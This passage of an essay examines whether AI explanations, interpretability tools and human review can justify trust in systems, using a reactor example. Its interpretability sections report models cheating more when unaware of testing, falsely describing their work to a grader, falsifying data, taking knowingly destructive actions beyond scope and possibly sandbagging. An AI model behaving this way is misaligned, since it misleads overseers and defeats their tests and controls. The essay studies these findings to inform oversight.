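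OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning that a task requires, so the argument from scrap paper still holds, though for fewer tasks than in 2025. Developers may be able to slow this decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a training method that made reasoning texts more informative and faithful, but leaves open whether the gains would survive further training. It also points out that a text that adds no information to the question cannot help a monitor, however clear the text or capable the monitor.

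### Features, circuits and interventions

A network's internal values can reveal influences that its written reasoning omits. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. The probes predicted whether the model would use a hint. Even before the model had written any reasoning, their predictions were as accurate as those of a language model that read the whole text, and probes applied after the reasoning were more accurate.

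Researchers use probes to test for things they have already thought to look for, and mechanistic interpretability to find out more generally what a network represents. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes how the field developed. Researchers first hoped that each artificial neuron would stand for one idea, and in image networks they found some neurons that responded to cars or wheels. But most neurons in language models responded to a mix of unrelated ideas, because a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

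Sparse autoencoders helped to separate the concepts. Let h be the list of activations at one layer. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller program that learns to rebuild h as a sum,

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction and each f is the strength of that direction in the current text. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activations plus a penalty on the total of the strengths. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero, so only a few directions are active at once. Researchers call the directions features, and label each one by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. One that Amodei mentions stands for musical genres that express discontent. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and he thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

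Features that act on one another form circuits. When the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates a feature for Dallas, which activates one for Texas. The Texas feature and "capital" together lead to Austin. Tracing a circuit comes closer than SHAP to describing how a model combined its inputs.

The labels are still guesses, because a feature that is strong whenever a text mentions fraud might represent fraud or just the style of legal documents. Researchers can test a label by replacing h with h + αd, where α sets the size of the change, and watching how the output changes. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

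A good intervention also needs a control, because any large push to the activations might disturb the output. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied a direction in the activations of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, that separated test questions from ordinary use. Pushing the activations along this direction changed the model's behaviour on three tasks, while pushing them along matched random directions reproduced none of the effects. Pushing along the studied direction also made the model slightly less accurate in general.

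This kind of evidence is much stronger than a heat map because it shows that changing one internal quantity changes the output, and other researchers can repeat the experiment. But a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations only approximately, and the part it misses may matter.

### Searching for a planted fault

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested these methods more realistically in a blind audit. A "red team" trained a fault into a language model, and several "blue teams" tried to find it without knowing what it was. Amodei's example of such a fault is a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task. Several blue teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

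This is good evidence that auditors can find a hidden fault without being told where to look. It is weaker evidence for interpretability, because only some of the successful teams are known to have relied on it. The auditors also knew that a fault existed, so a team that had found nothing would keep looking. A team auditing a normal model before release doesn't know whether there is a fault and has to decide when to stop.

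### Models that recognise tests

Language models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then act differently. This makes behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use. Interpretability might help with this problem.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the web forum LessWrong, reports a test that gave Anthropic's models a tempting way to cheat on a task. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a behavioural benchmark. The same sentence made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. A tester who saw only the runs with that sentence would have underestimated Fable 5.2's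 cheating almost fivefold. Peralice calls the results very tentative, and few real tests include such a plain statement that they are tests.

peralice also skimmed some runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating and at first concluded, from Fable's own account of its work, that the grader was faulty. In fact the account was false. The model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from the ones in its code.

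Mistaking a real environment for a test can also be dangerous. According to OpenAI's system card, models from other developers have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before taking actions outside their permitted scope. An operator therefore has to worry both about a model that behaves well only in tests and about one that behaves recklessly in a real plant because it mistakes the plant for a test.

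Testers have begun to discount their own results because models often show awareness of being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning text showed awareness of being in a test in 41.1 per cent of samples at one setting and 50.6 per cent at a higher setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, meaning whether its behaviour matches what its developers intend. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue any alignment assessment of a leading model because the model voiced awareness of being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

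### Interpretability in system cards

The simplest check for test awareness is to read the text for signs of it. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with Astra and found such signs in 9.6 per cent of them, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the tasks where neither model showed these signs, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. This is useful evidence, but it cannot rule out awareness that does not appear in the text, and Astra puts less into words than Sol did. OpenAI says it is investigating alternatives, including methods that monitor activations.

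Anthropic already examines its models' internal workings for this purpose. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that the actions are transgressive. The behaviour alone could not have shown this, because the files are gone whether a model deleted them by mistake or registered the deletion as forbidden. The difference matters for fixing the problem, because better information might prevent the mistake but would not stop a model that already has that information.

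Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of those methods, lists features labelled "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". People or programs chose these labels after inspecting the features, and a feature labelled as guilt need not involve anything like a human feeling.

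The same system card describes a search for unspoken test awareness in the model's activations. Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that Anthropic then suppressed this awareness to see whether the model's behaviour changed. If a model cheats in 2 per cent of tests normally but 10 per cent with the awareness suppressed, the lower figure was partly due to the model recognising the test. If the rate stays at 2 per cent, the result is more believable, provided that the intervention really did remove the awareness.

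That proviso is hard to meet. A probe for test awareness may have learned to detect the format of typical test prompts instead, as the researcher Devbunova has warned. One remedy is to build a model for which researchers already know when it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) trained a model to emit a coded marker when it recognised a test but not mention the test in plain language, so that researchers could check whether interpretability methods detect the recognition. The marker is an imperfect reference, because it only partly matched the test awareness that the original model had put into words. The correlation was 0.26 overall, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and 0.42 for awareness that a question came from a test.

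Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports how often internal signs of test awareness were connected to a specific choice the model made. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10, with 6 or more indicating such a connection. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

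*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or even in which direction. This seems fair, because readers of the card know that the audit's results need adjusting but not by how much, and someone deciding whether to rely on the model needs the adjusted figure.

### Amodei and Nanda on how far interpretability can go

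Amodei argues for interpretability partly because behavioural evidence is weak. He writes that trying to detect deceit by watching what a model says is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists. Companies also avoid using AI in safety-critical settings because they cannot set firm limits on its errors, and he thinks seeing inside the models would help to set them. He wants something like an MRI scan for AI that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of faults. In April 2025 he bet that the field would achieve this within five to ten years, and said Anthropic aimed for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

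Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied the following month in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025). He accepts that a deceptive model could tell its testers whatever they want to hear, but objects that people hold behavioural tests to a strict standard and then assume that interpretability would meet it. Interpretability tools also make errors, and nobody can fully separate the concepts that overlap inside the network. He doubts that any method can give high confidence about a complex property of a complex system across unpredictable situations. He roughly defines high reliability as a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe.

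Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability, as one of several imperfect checks. An additional check helps only if it catches faults the others miss. If behavioural tests miss one hidden fault in ten, and an internal probe independently misses one in ten, together they miss one in a hundred. If both miss the same faults, the probe adds nothing. Interpretability is plausibly the more independent kind of check, because a model would have to do more than choose the right words to fool it.

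Nanda has since moved further from the field's original ambition. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, he said that his team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now picked tasks on which it could measure success (Nanda, 2025). One reason was Anthropic's work on test awareness, where simple activation steering had worked better than complicated methods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he called himself a convert to probes, a "really boring technique" that works. Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarised him as believing that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

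Anthropic's recent system cards are closer to Nanda's view of interpretability than to the idea of an MRI scan for AI. Anthropic uses interpretability in them to answer specific questions, such as whether a model recognised a test, alongside a great deal of behavioural testing. Nanda made a large exception to his scepticism, saying he could not predict what would happen once AI systems were doing much of the research themselves.

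### Finding a fault and showing that there is none

Much of the disagreement is about what people want an audit to prove. To show that a model has a hidden objective, an auditor needs to find it once and confirm it by intervention, but ruling one out requires knowing how likely the search would have been to find one. Nanda asks in a post how much of a model people would have to understand to rule out deception, and whether 99 per cent would be enough.

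Suppose that 1 in 100 models has a hidden objective, and that an audit detects 90 per cent of these objectives and never raises a false alarm. Out of 10,000 models, 100 have a hidden objective and the audit detects 90. The other 10 are among the 9,910 models that pass, so a model that passes has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a hidden objective. If the audit detects only half, the chance is about 1 in 200. In both cases a model that fails certainly has a hidden objective, so the detection rate affects only how much confidence a pass justifies.

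Nobody knows the detection rate for faults that arise by accident in ordinary training. Blind audits can measure the rate for planted faults, but a fault that a red team planted over a few weeks may be easier or harder to find than one that developed by itself. Developers expect the rate to be low for some faults. Transformer, an AI news publication, quotes OpenAI as writing that if Astra secretly underperformed on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

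Anthropic tries to get round this by combining several lines of evidence. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that a model is very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The argument draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way Anthropic trained the models in question, and tests of the finished models. Safety engineers call this kind of structured argument a safety case. One limitation the report lists is that test awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. In a system card the following month, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

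## Whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

Many organisations deal with doubts about an AI system by having a person make the final decision, and European Union law requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The idea is that the system recommends a decision, an explanation shows the grounds for it, and a person rejects it if those grounds look wrong. If this worked at the reactor, the chemist would not need proof that the network is reliable, because she would catch its mistakes as they happened.

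Explanations sometimes expose a model's mistakes. In *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024) describe a model that predicted which intensive-care patients would die, partly from whether a priest had visited them. A doctor who knew this would stop trusting the model if the pattern of visits changed. But Abgrall and colleagues also warn that clinicians seem to get worse at spotting major errors when they use models that emphasise explainability, perhaps because the extra information overloads them.

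Reviewers can over-rely on the system by following it when it is wrong, or under-rely on it by rejecting its advice when it is right. Appropriate reliance avoids both errors. General scepticism doesn't achieve this, because it replaces over-reliance with under-reliance.

### Experiments on reviewers

To measure the two failures separately, researchers need to know what a person would have decided alone. Otherwise, when the person and the AI agree on a wrong answer, researchers can't tell whether the AI misled the person. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues (2023) therefore asked people to answer first, then showed them the AI's answer and let them revise their own. They counted only the cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's.

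In one study, 200 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice. About half also saw LIME explanations, which highlighted the words that had influenced the AI. Without explanations, participants kept their own answer about 70 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 72 per cent of the time when it was wrong, so they could barely tell good advice from bad. With explanations, the figures were 61 and 69 per cent. The explanations reduced under-reliance, though only just significantly, and had no measurable effect on over-reliance. Neither group's final answers were significantly more accurate than the answers they gave alone.

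*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) cites this experiment as a case of people ignoring an AI that was 86 per cent accurate. The AI was that accurate on the full dataset, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the 16 reviews each person saw so that it was right on only half. Anyone who followed it every time would have scored 50 per cent, worse than participants did by themselves.

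Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. Each clinician judged two cases alone and six with an AI prediction, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). Three of the six predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used.

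Clinicians working alone made the correct diagnosis about 73 per cent of the time. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that normal AI predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heatmaps as explanations, while biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which should have alerted clinicians to the problem. Yet the accuracy of clinicians who saw them still fell by about nine points, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

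One possible reason reviewers miss errors is that they don't study the explanations when the AI is wrong. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) used eye-tracking glasses to record where 19 intensive-care doctors looked while treating a mannequin. The doctors looked at the AI's screen more often when it suggested an unsafe drug dose, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704 for safe doses. Almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation rather than the four explanations beside it. The doctors still rated explanations as useful, at 3.2 out of 4. With so few participants, the study could have missed a real difference in attention to the explanations.

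Studies of language models show a similar pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. It also describes a 400-person trial of three remedies: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. All three reduced over-reliance in at least some settings, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance.

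### Do better systems make worse reviewers?

A reviewer who rarely finds a mistake has less reason to look for one. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models this as a choice about effort. Suppose a recruiter weighs the effort of checking a CV properly at a tenth of the value of a correct decision. She skips the check whenever the AI's recommendation leaves her more than 90 per cent sure of the answer. A more accurate AI makes her that sure more often, so she checks less and misses a larger share of its remaining errors.

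He tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 CVs to find candidates who were good at maths. The CVs described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked alone. Others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75, 85 or 100 per cent of the time, and he told them how accurate it was.

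Recruiters judged CVs correctly 72.3 per cent of the time alone, 74.4 per cent with an AI that was 85 per cent accurate, and 75.4 per cent with one that was 75 per cent accurate. The management scholar Ethan Mollick writes that recruiters with the better AI did worse than those with the weaker AI or none at all, but they did slightly better than those with none. The gap between the two AI groups could easily be chance (p = 0.52), and it reached borderline significance only on a second measure that took account of recruiters' confidence. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the result would replicate, partly because the two groups also read differently worded descriptions of their AI. There is stronger evidence that recruiters put in less effort with the better AI, since they spent about 30 seconds on each CV with the weaker AI and 19 seconds with the better one.

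Collins points out that under-reliance on the AI did much more damage in the same experiment than inattention did. The recruiters received recommendations that were 85 per cent accurate, but their decisions were only 74 per cent accurate. Even those with the perfect AI wrongly rejected about 15 per cent of its recommendations, although Dell'Acqua had told them that it was almost always correct. Experienced recruiters gained less from the perfect AI than inexperienced ones did.

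Over-reliance can still be severe when the AI is wrong. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports an experiment with 758 knowledge workers, run with the Boston Consulting Group. Mollick describes one task that the researchers picked to mislead the AI, using a tricky statistical issue and misleading data. Consultants solved it 84 per cent of the time without AI, but 60 to 70 per cent with it.

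### Results across hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments. They measured differences in standard deviations, a scale on which 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. People working with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding explanations made no significant difference.

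The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One of the experiments found both outcomes with an AI that was 73 per cent accurate at each of two tasks. People identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This weakens the case for human review as a safeguard, since organisations usually bring in an AI because it is better than their staff.

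*AutoAnalysis* by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), an update covering generative AI, uses AI agents to find and analyse new studies. It includes 420 papers, nearly all of them new, and reaches much the same result. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but underperformed the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. This time, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. That could mean they help people judge the advice, or just that they persuade people to follow an AI that is usually right. The comparison is between different experiments, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

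Most of these experiments involve short, low-stakes tasks, and many use online workers, so a trained operator might do better. But the AI was often wrong in these studies, while a reviewer in a well-run plant might wait decades to see an error. If the reactor had one real emergency a month and the network missed one in a thousand, it would miss one about every 83 years.

### Adding a reviewer to the reactor

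Suppose the chemist can order a shutdown when the network fails to, and can cancel one that it orders. Let p be the network's failure rate in real emergencies, m the chance that she misses its error, and o the chance that she cancels a correct shutdown. Then

failure with review = p·m + (1 − p)·o.

With p = 0.001, m = 0.3 and o = 0.02, this is 0.0003 + 0.01998, or about 0.020. The chemist catches 70 per cent of the network's misses, but her review still makes an emergency about twenty times more likely to go without a shutdown. The network handles 999 emergencies correctly for every one it misses, and she might wrongly cancel the shutdown in any of those 999.

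These values of m and o are not pessimistic. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people failed to override about 60 per cent of the wrong advice, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters rejected 15 per cent of perfect advice. The chemist also has good reason to doubt the network's alarms. The costs require it to stop the reactor at a 1 in 1,000 probability of danger, so 999 of every 1,000 such shutdowns are needless. An operator who has seen hundreds of false alarms will be tempted to cancel the next shutdown.

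Review makes the plant safer only if the errors she corrects outnumber those she introduces:

p·(1 − m) > (1 − p)·o.

Schemmer and colleagues derive an equivalent condition for AI advice in general. With m = 0.3 and o = 0.02, that condition holds only if the network fails in more than about 1 in 36 emergencies. The same chemist would cut a network's failure rate from 5 per cent to 3.4 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern, in which people improve the results of weak systems but worsen those of strong ones.

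The plant could also take away her power to cancel. Then o is zero and the failure rate falls to p·m, or 0.0003. Review then helps however good the network is, though it causes some extra needless shutdowns. But 0.0003 is still three times the plant's limit of 1 in 10,000. To meet the limit, she would have to catch at least nine in ten of the network's misses.

### Why independent errors matter

A second check adds little if it misses the same faults as the first, as with behavioural tests and probes of language models. If the chemist misses 1 emergency in 20 when working alone, and her errors are independent of the network's, m is 0.05 and the combined failure rate is 0.00005, well within the limit. If the network fails because a temperature sensor has stuck, and she reads the same sensor, m is close to 1 and her review adds almost nothing.

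Seeing the system's answer first also makes a reviewer less independent. The clinicians in Jabbour's study were right about 73 per cent of the time on their own and about 62 per cent after seeing a biased prediction. Asking reviewers to decide before they see the advice may reduce this effect, but it doubles the work.

The system's errors must also have a pattern that someone can recognise. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if the errors are random, a reviewer cannot identify them and should always follow either their own judgement or the system's, whichever is more accurate on average. A network that fails whenever the reactor runs on a new catalyst is much easier to supervise than one that fails unpredictably.

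### Explanations that make checking easier

Some explanations help reviewers check an answer. Someone told that 7,031 is not prime can't easily tell whether this is true, but if the explanation is that 7,031 = 79 × 89, she can multiply to find out. The explanation doesn't show her how the computer found the factors, but she doesn't need to know that. A heatmap, by contrast, describes the system but leaves its answer as hard to check as before.

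Buijsman cites two studies in which researchers designed explanations for a particular task so that people could check the AI more easily (Vasconcelos et al., 2023; de Jong et al., 2025). Over-reliance fell and overall performance improved. He also describes an experiment by Spatola (2024) in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Those who saw only its answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and they kept relying on it after its accuracy dropped.

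Other results also suggest that people need evidence about the answer more than an account of the system. In the language-model experiment in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, people over-relied on the model less when it cited sources or when its wrong explanations were visibly inconsistent. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed another study of fake hotel reviews and found that stating the AI's accuracy did more than heatmaps to help people decide when to follow it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence tended to rely less on the AI, while those who used its explanations tended to rely on it more. This last result is only a correlation, and sceptical people may be more likely to look at evidence.

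At the reactor, such an explanation is easiest to imagine for a shutdown. The network's explanation could include a pressure reading above a known limit, which the chemist could check on a separate gauge. The decision to carry on, which is the one that can kill people, is harder to support this way because it rests on the absence of danger, and no single reading would confirm that.

### Buijsman's argument and remedy

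Buijsman argues that anyone who cares about outcomes should want explanations as well as accuracy. Many defenders of opaque AI say that if a system diagnoses more accurately than a doctor, fewer patients come to harm, so insisting on explanations leads to more deaths. Buijsman replies that patients are affected by the final decision, which a doctor usually makes after seeing the system's output. If doctors follow the system when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right, a more accurate system can leave patients no better off, or worse off. People also find it harder to correct mistakes afterwards if nobody knows the reasons for them.

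The first half of this argument is well supported, but the second is weaker because feature scores and similar explanations improved decisions little or not at all in most tests. Buijsman replies that participants in these tests did not understand the system any better afterwards, so we can learn little from them about what real understanding would do. This is fair, but it leaves the benefit of real understanding mostly untested. He also accepts that there is no outcome-based case against an opaque system that still produces better results despite these problems.

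Collins looks at similar evidence and concludes that organisations should remove people from simple prediction tasks. On outcomes alone, he has the stronger case wherever the system's accuracy is well established and holds up in use. Buijsman's alternative is to change what the AI does, so that a person can explain the final decision without referring to it. He gives three examples:

- An AI for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish them. It does not say whether the patient has sepsis. Doctors decide from the test results, which they know how to interpret.
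- In a Swedish breast-screening trial, one radiologist and an AI examined each scan independently, replacing the usual two radiologists. If either suspected cancer, the patient went for more tests. The method saved work and detected more cancers.
- A health insurer lets an AI approve straightforward claims. Employees examine the rest without its help, so a person can explain every rejection.

These arrangements deal with over-reliance better than any explanation in the experiments did, because nobody has to decide whether to believe an AI's verdict. The AI still has some influence, since a doctor may never order a test that the sepsis system fails to suggest. Buijsman notes that his argument assumes doctors stay skilled at choosing tests.

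### Decisions that take seconds

All three arrangements also need time. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent about 20 seconds on each CV when working alone, and the doctors in the eye-tracking study spent more than five minutes on each case. If a reaction can run out of control in 30 seconds, the chemist can't order a laboratory test and wait for the result, so the sepsis arrangement wouldn't help her.

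The insurance arrangement fails at the reactor for a different reason. It works in insurance because the AI makes only the decision that is safe for the customer, while people make the harmful one. At the reactor, the safe decision is to shut down, and the network could make it alone. But the dangerous decision is to keep running, and it recurs every second, so no employee could review each one.

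Breast screening is the closest model for the plant. Two independent observers would watch the reactor, and either could stop it. The second observer would have to react within seconds and never lose concentration, which suggests using a simple automatic device with its own sensors. People could still help with slower decisions, such as whether to restart after a shutdown, when to replace a sensor and whether to install the network at all. Buijsman's remedy therefore applies to much of the plant's work, but not to the decision the network is meant for.

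Some financial regulators have similar doubts about human review. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important. At the reactor, this would mean making a named manager answerable for the network's design, testing and limits, without asking anyone to approve each output. The manager would have a strong reason to find out the true value of p, but would still need a way to determine it.

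## Reliability as justification and the testing it needs

A manager who knew that the network missed fewer than 1 in 10,000 real emergencies might not mind being unable to explain its decisions. Several philosophers consider this reasonable because they think a system's reliability can justify trust in it without an explanation. If they are right, the justification depends on showing that the system is reliable, and the amount of testing this takes rises steeply as the tolerable failure rate falls.

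### The comparison with medicines

The philosopher Alex John London compares opaque AI systems with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, although nobody is sure why it works. In both cases they had good evidence that the drug helped.

London adds that plausible explanations have often misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was false. Researchers also gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped the trial early because these people developed more cancer and died more often than the control group. London concludes that where people understand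 causes poorly, careful testing matters more than explanation, and that choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to follow harms patients.

London also reinterprets an example his opponents often use. A neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true, but only because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die under standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it to answer a different question, such as who needs care most. He would limit each system to the exact task on which testers have validated it. They would check it on several datasets, compare it with standard care in trials and keep auditing it once it was in use.

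These are good rules, but the asthma case still seems to support looking inside the network. A hospital that tested it on past patients would have found it accurate, yet the odd link between asthma and survival showed that it was predicting the wrong thing.

The comparison with drugs also suits some fields better than others. London accepts that structural engineers can explain their designs, because they know enough about the causes to calculate how a bridge will behave. A chemical reactor is more like a bridge than a human body in this respect, so asking for reasons is fairer there than in psychiatry. But a chemist who understands the reactor still doesn't know how often the network will fail.

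*Against Interpretability* (Krishnan, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Krishnan argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justification or avoiding discrimination, so they should look for whatever achieves that end, which may not involve interpreting the algorithm. She also thinks the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, though she doesn't go so far as to say that people should abandon the concept. According to Pedeferri's 2021 summary, she compares explaining a network's inner workings to describing how your neurons are firing when someone asks the reason for your answer. At the reactor, following her advice would mean stating the goal, a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, and then finding the best way to establish it.

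### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Jongsma argue that explaining one opaque program with another only moves the problem of trust, and they propose computational reliabilism instead. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Durán and Formanek's *Grounds for trust* (2019) gives the example of someone who is justified in believing that 2 + 2 = 4 because counting small numbers is usually reliable. That paper applies the theory to computer simulations, and Durán and Jongsma extend it to medical AI. They argue that if a system that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable, hospital staff are justified in believing that a given dose is right.

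The staff then need some way to tell that the system is reliable. Durán and Jongsma take over four reliability indicators from the earlier work:

- Verification and validation. Verification compares a program's answers with known solutions, and validation compares them with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects something real or just a quirk of the model.
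- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.
- Expert knowledge, meaning the judgement of people who know the field.

They add that transparency could serve as a further indicator. In *Beyond transparency*, a later version of the theory, Durán (2025) sorts indicators into three types, which concern an algorithm's technical performance, the scientific practice around it, and the social process by which a community comes to accept it. He compares this with a microscope, which scientists trust because its makers used the laws of optics, its users know what they are looking at, and other scientists can accept or reject what those users report.

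Durán argues that a reliable system must tend to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not yet come up, so a good track record is not enough. His example is a network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, using about 1,850 identity photographs. The network scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 means that it always ranks a criminal above a non-criminal and 0.5 is chance. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggested that it had found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán still argues that the network's output cannot justify believing that someone is a criminal, because developers can manufacture high accuracy by choosing the data and settings, and because facial features are no basis for such a belief.

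The example shows why an accuracy score alone is not enough, but it also raises a problem for the theory. The network had passed several tests that look like reliability indicators, and Durán rejects it largely because of background knowledge about faces and crime. Someone without that knowledge might have counted the indicators and approved the network.

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) asks for more than reliability. He argues that scientists can trust the developers of an opaque model without full transparency, just as they trust colleagues whose minds are opaque. But he wants the developers to meet five conditions, including expert validation, continued monitoring and post hoc explanations that are faithful enough for the purpose.

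Computational reliabilism does not say how reliable a system must be, which is a more serious problem for the reactor. Durán defines a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time. A network that missed one emergency in a hundred would easily qualify, though it would fail a hundred times as often as the plant allows. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma write that different indicators deliver different degrees of trust, and that others may add to the list and rank it. This reply is sensible, but it does not give the plant a way to turn four good indicators into a probability.

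### From justified belief to justified action

Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability can justify believing an output but not, by itself, acting on it, and Véliz and colleagues agree. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that detects an increased risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Doctors who accept that the algorithm is reliable, and who all want to keep the baby safe, can still disagree about treatment. Some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill.

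The disagreement is about whether doctors can keep the two questions apart when the system is opaque. Véliz and colleagues object that the questions often blur together in medicine, because a recommendation may have values built into it that neither doctor nor patient can see. Durán and Jongsma blame threats to patients' autonomy on a lack of choice, not on opacity. They want the system to rank several suitable treatments and list their risks and side effects, so that patients can choose according to their own values. This would help, but the ranking may rest on a judgement that a longer life is always better, and the patient might not be able to tell.

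In their reply, Durán and Jongsma agree that the weight an opaque system should have in treatment decisions is still an open question. They expect doctors to be able to judge at least whether an output is reasonable and whether the input data are good. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) similarly treats reliability as a source of defeasible reasons to use an output in action and deliberation. Further information can overturn these reasons.

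All of this assumes that somebody has time to deliberate after the system gives its output. At the reactor nobody does, so the managers must decide before they install the network how bad a missed emergency would be and how often they can tolerate one. They set the limit at 1 in 10,000, and they are justified in relying on the network only if it meets that limit. They therefore need to measure its failure rate.

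### The zero-failure rule

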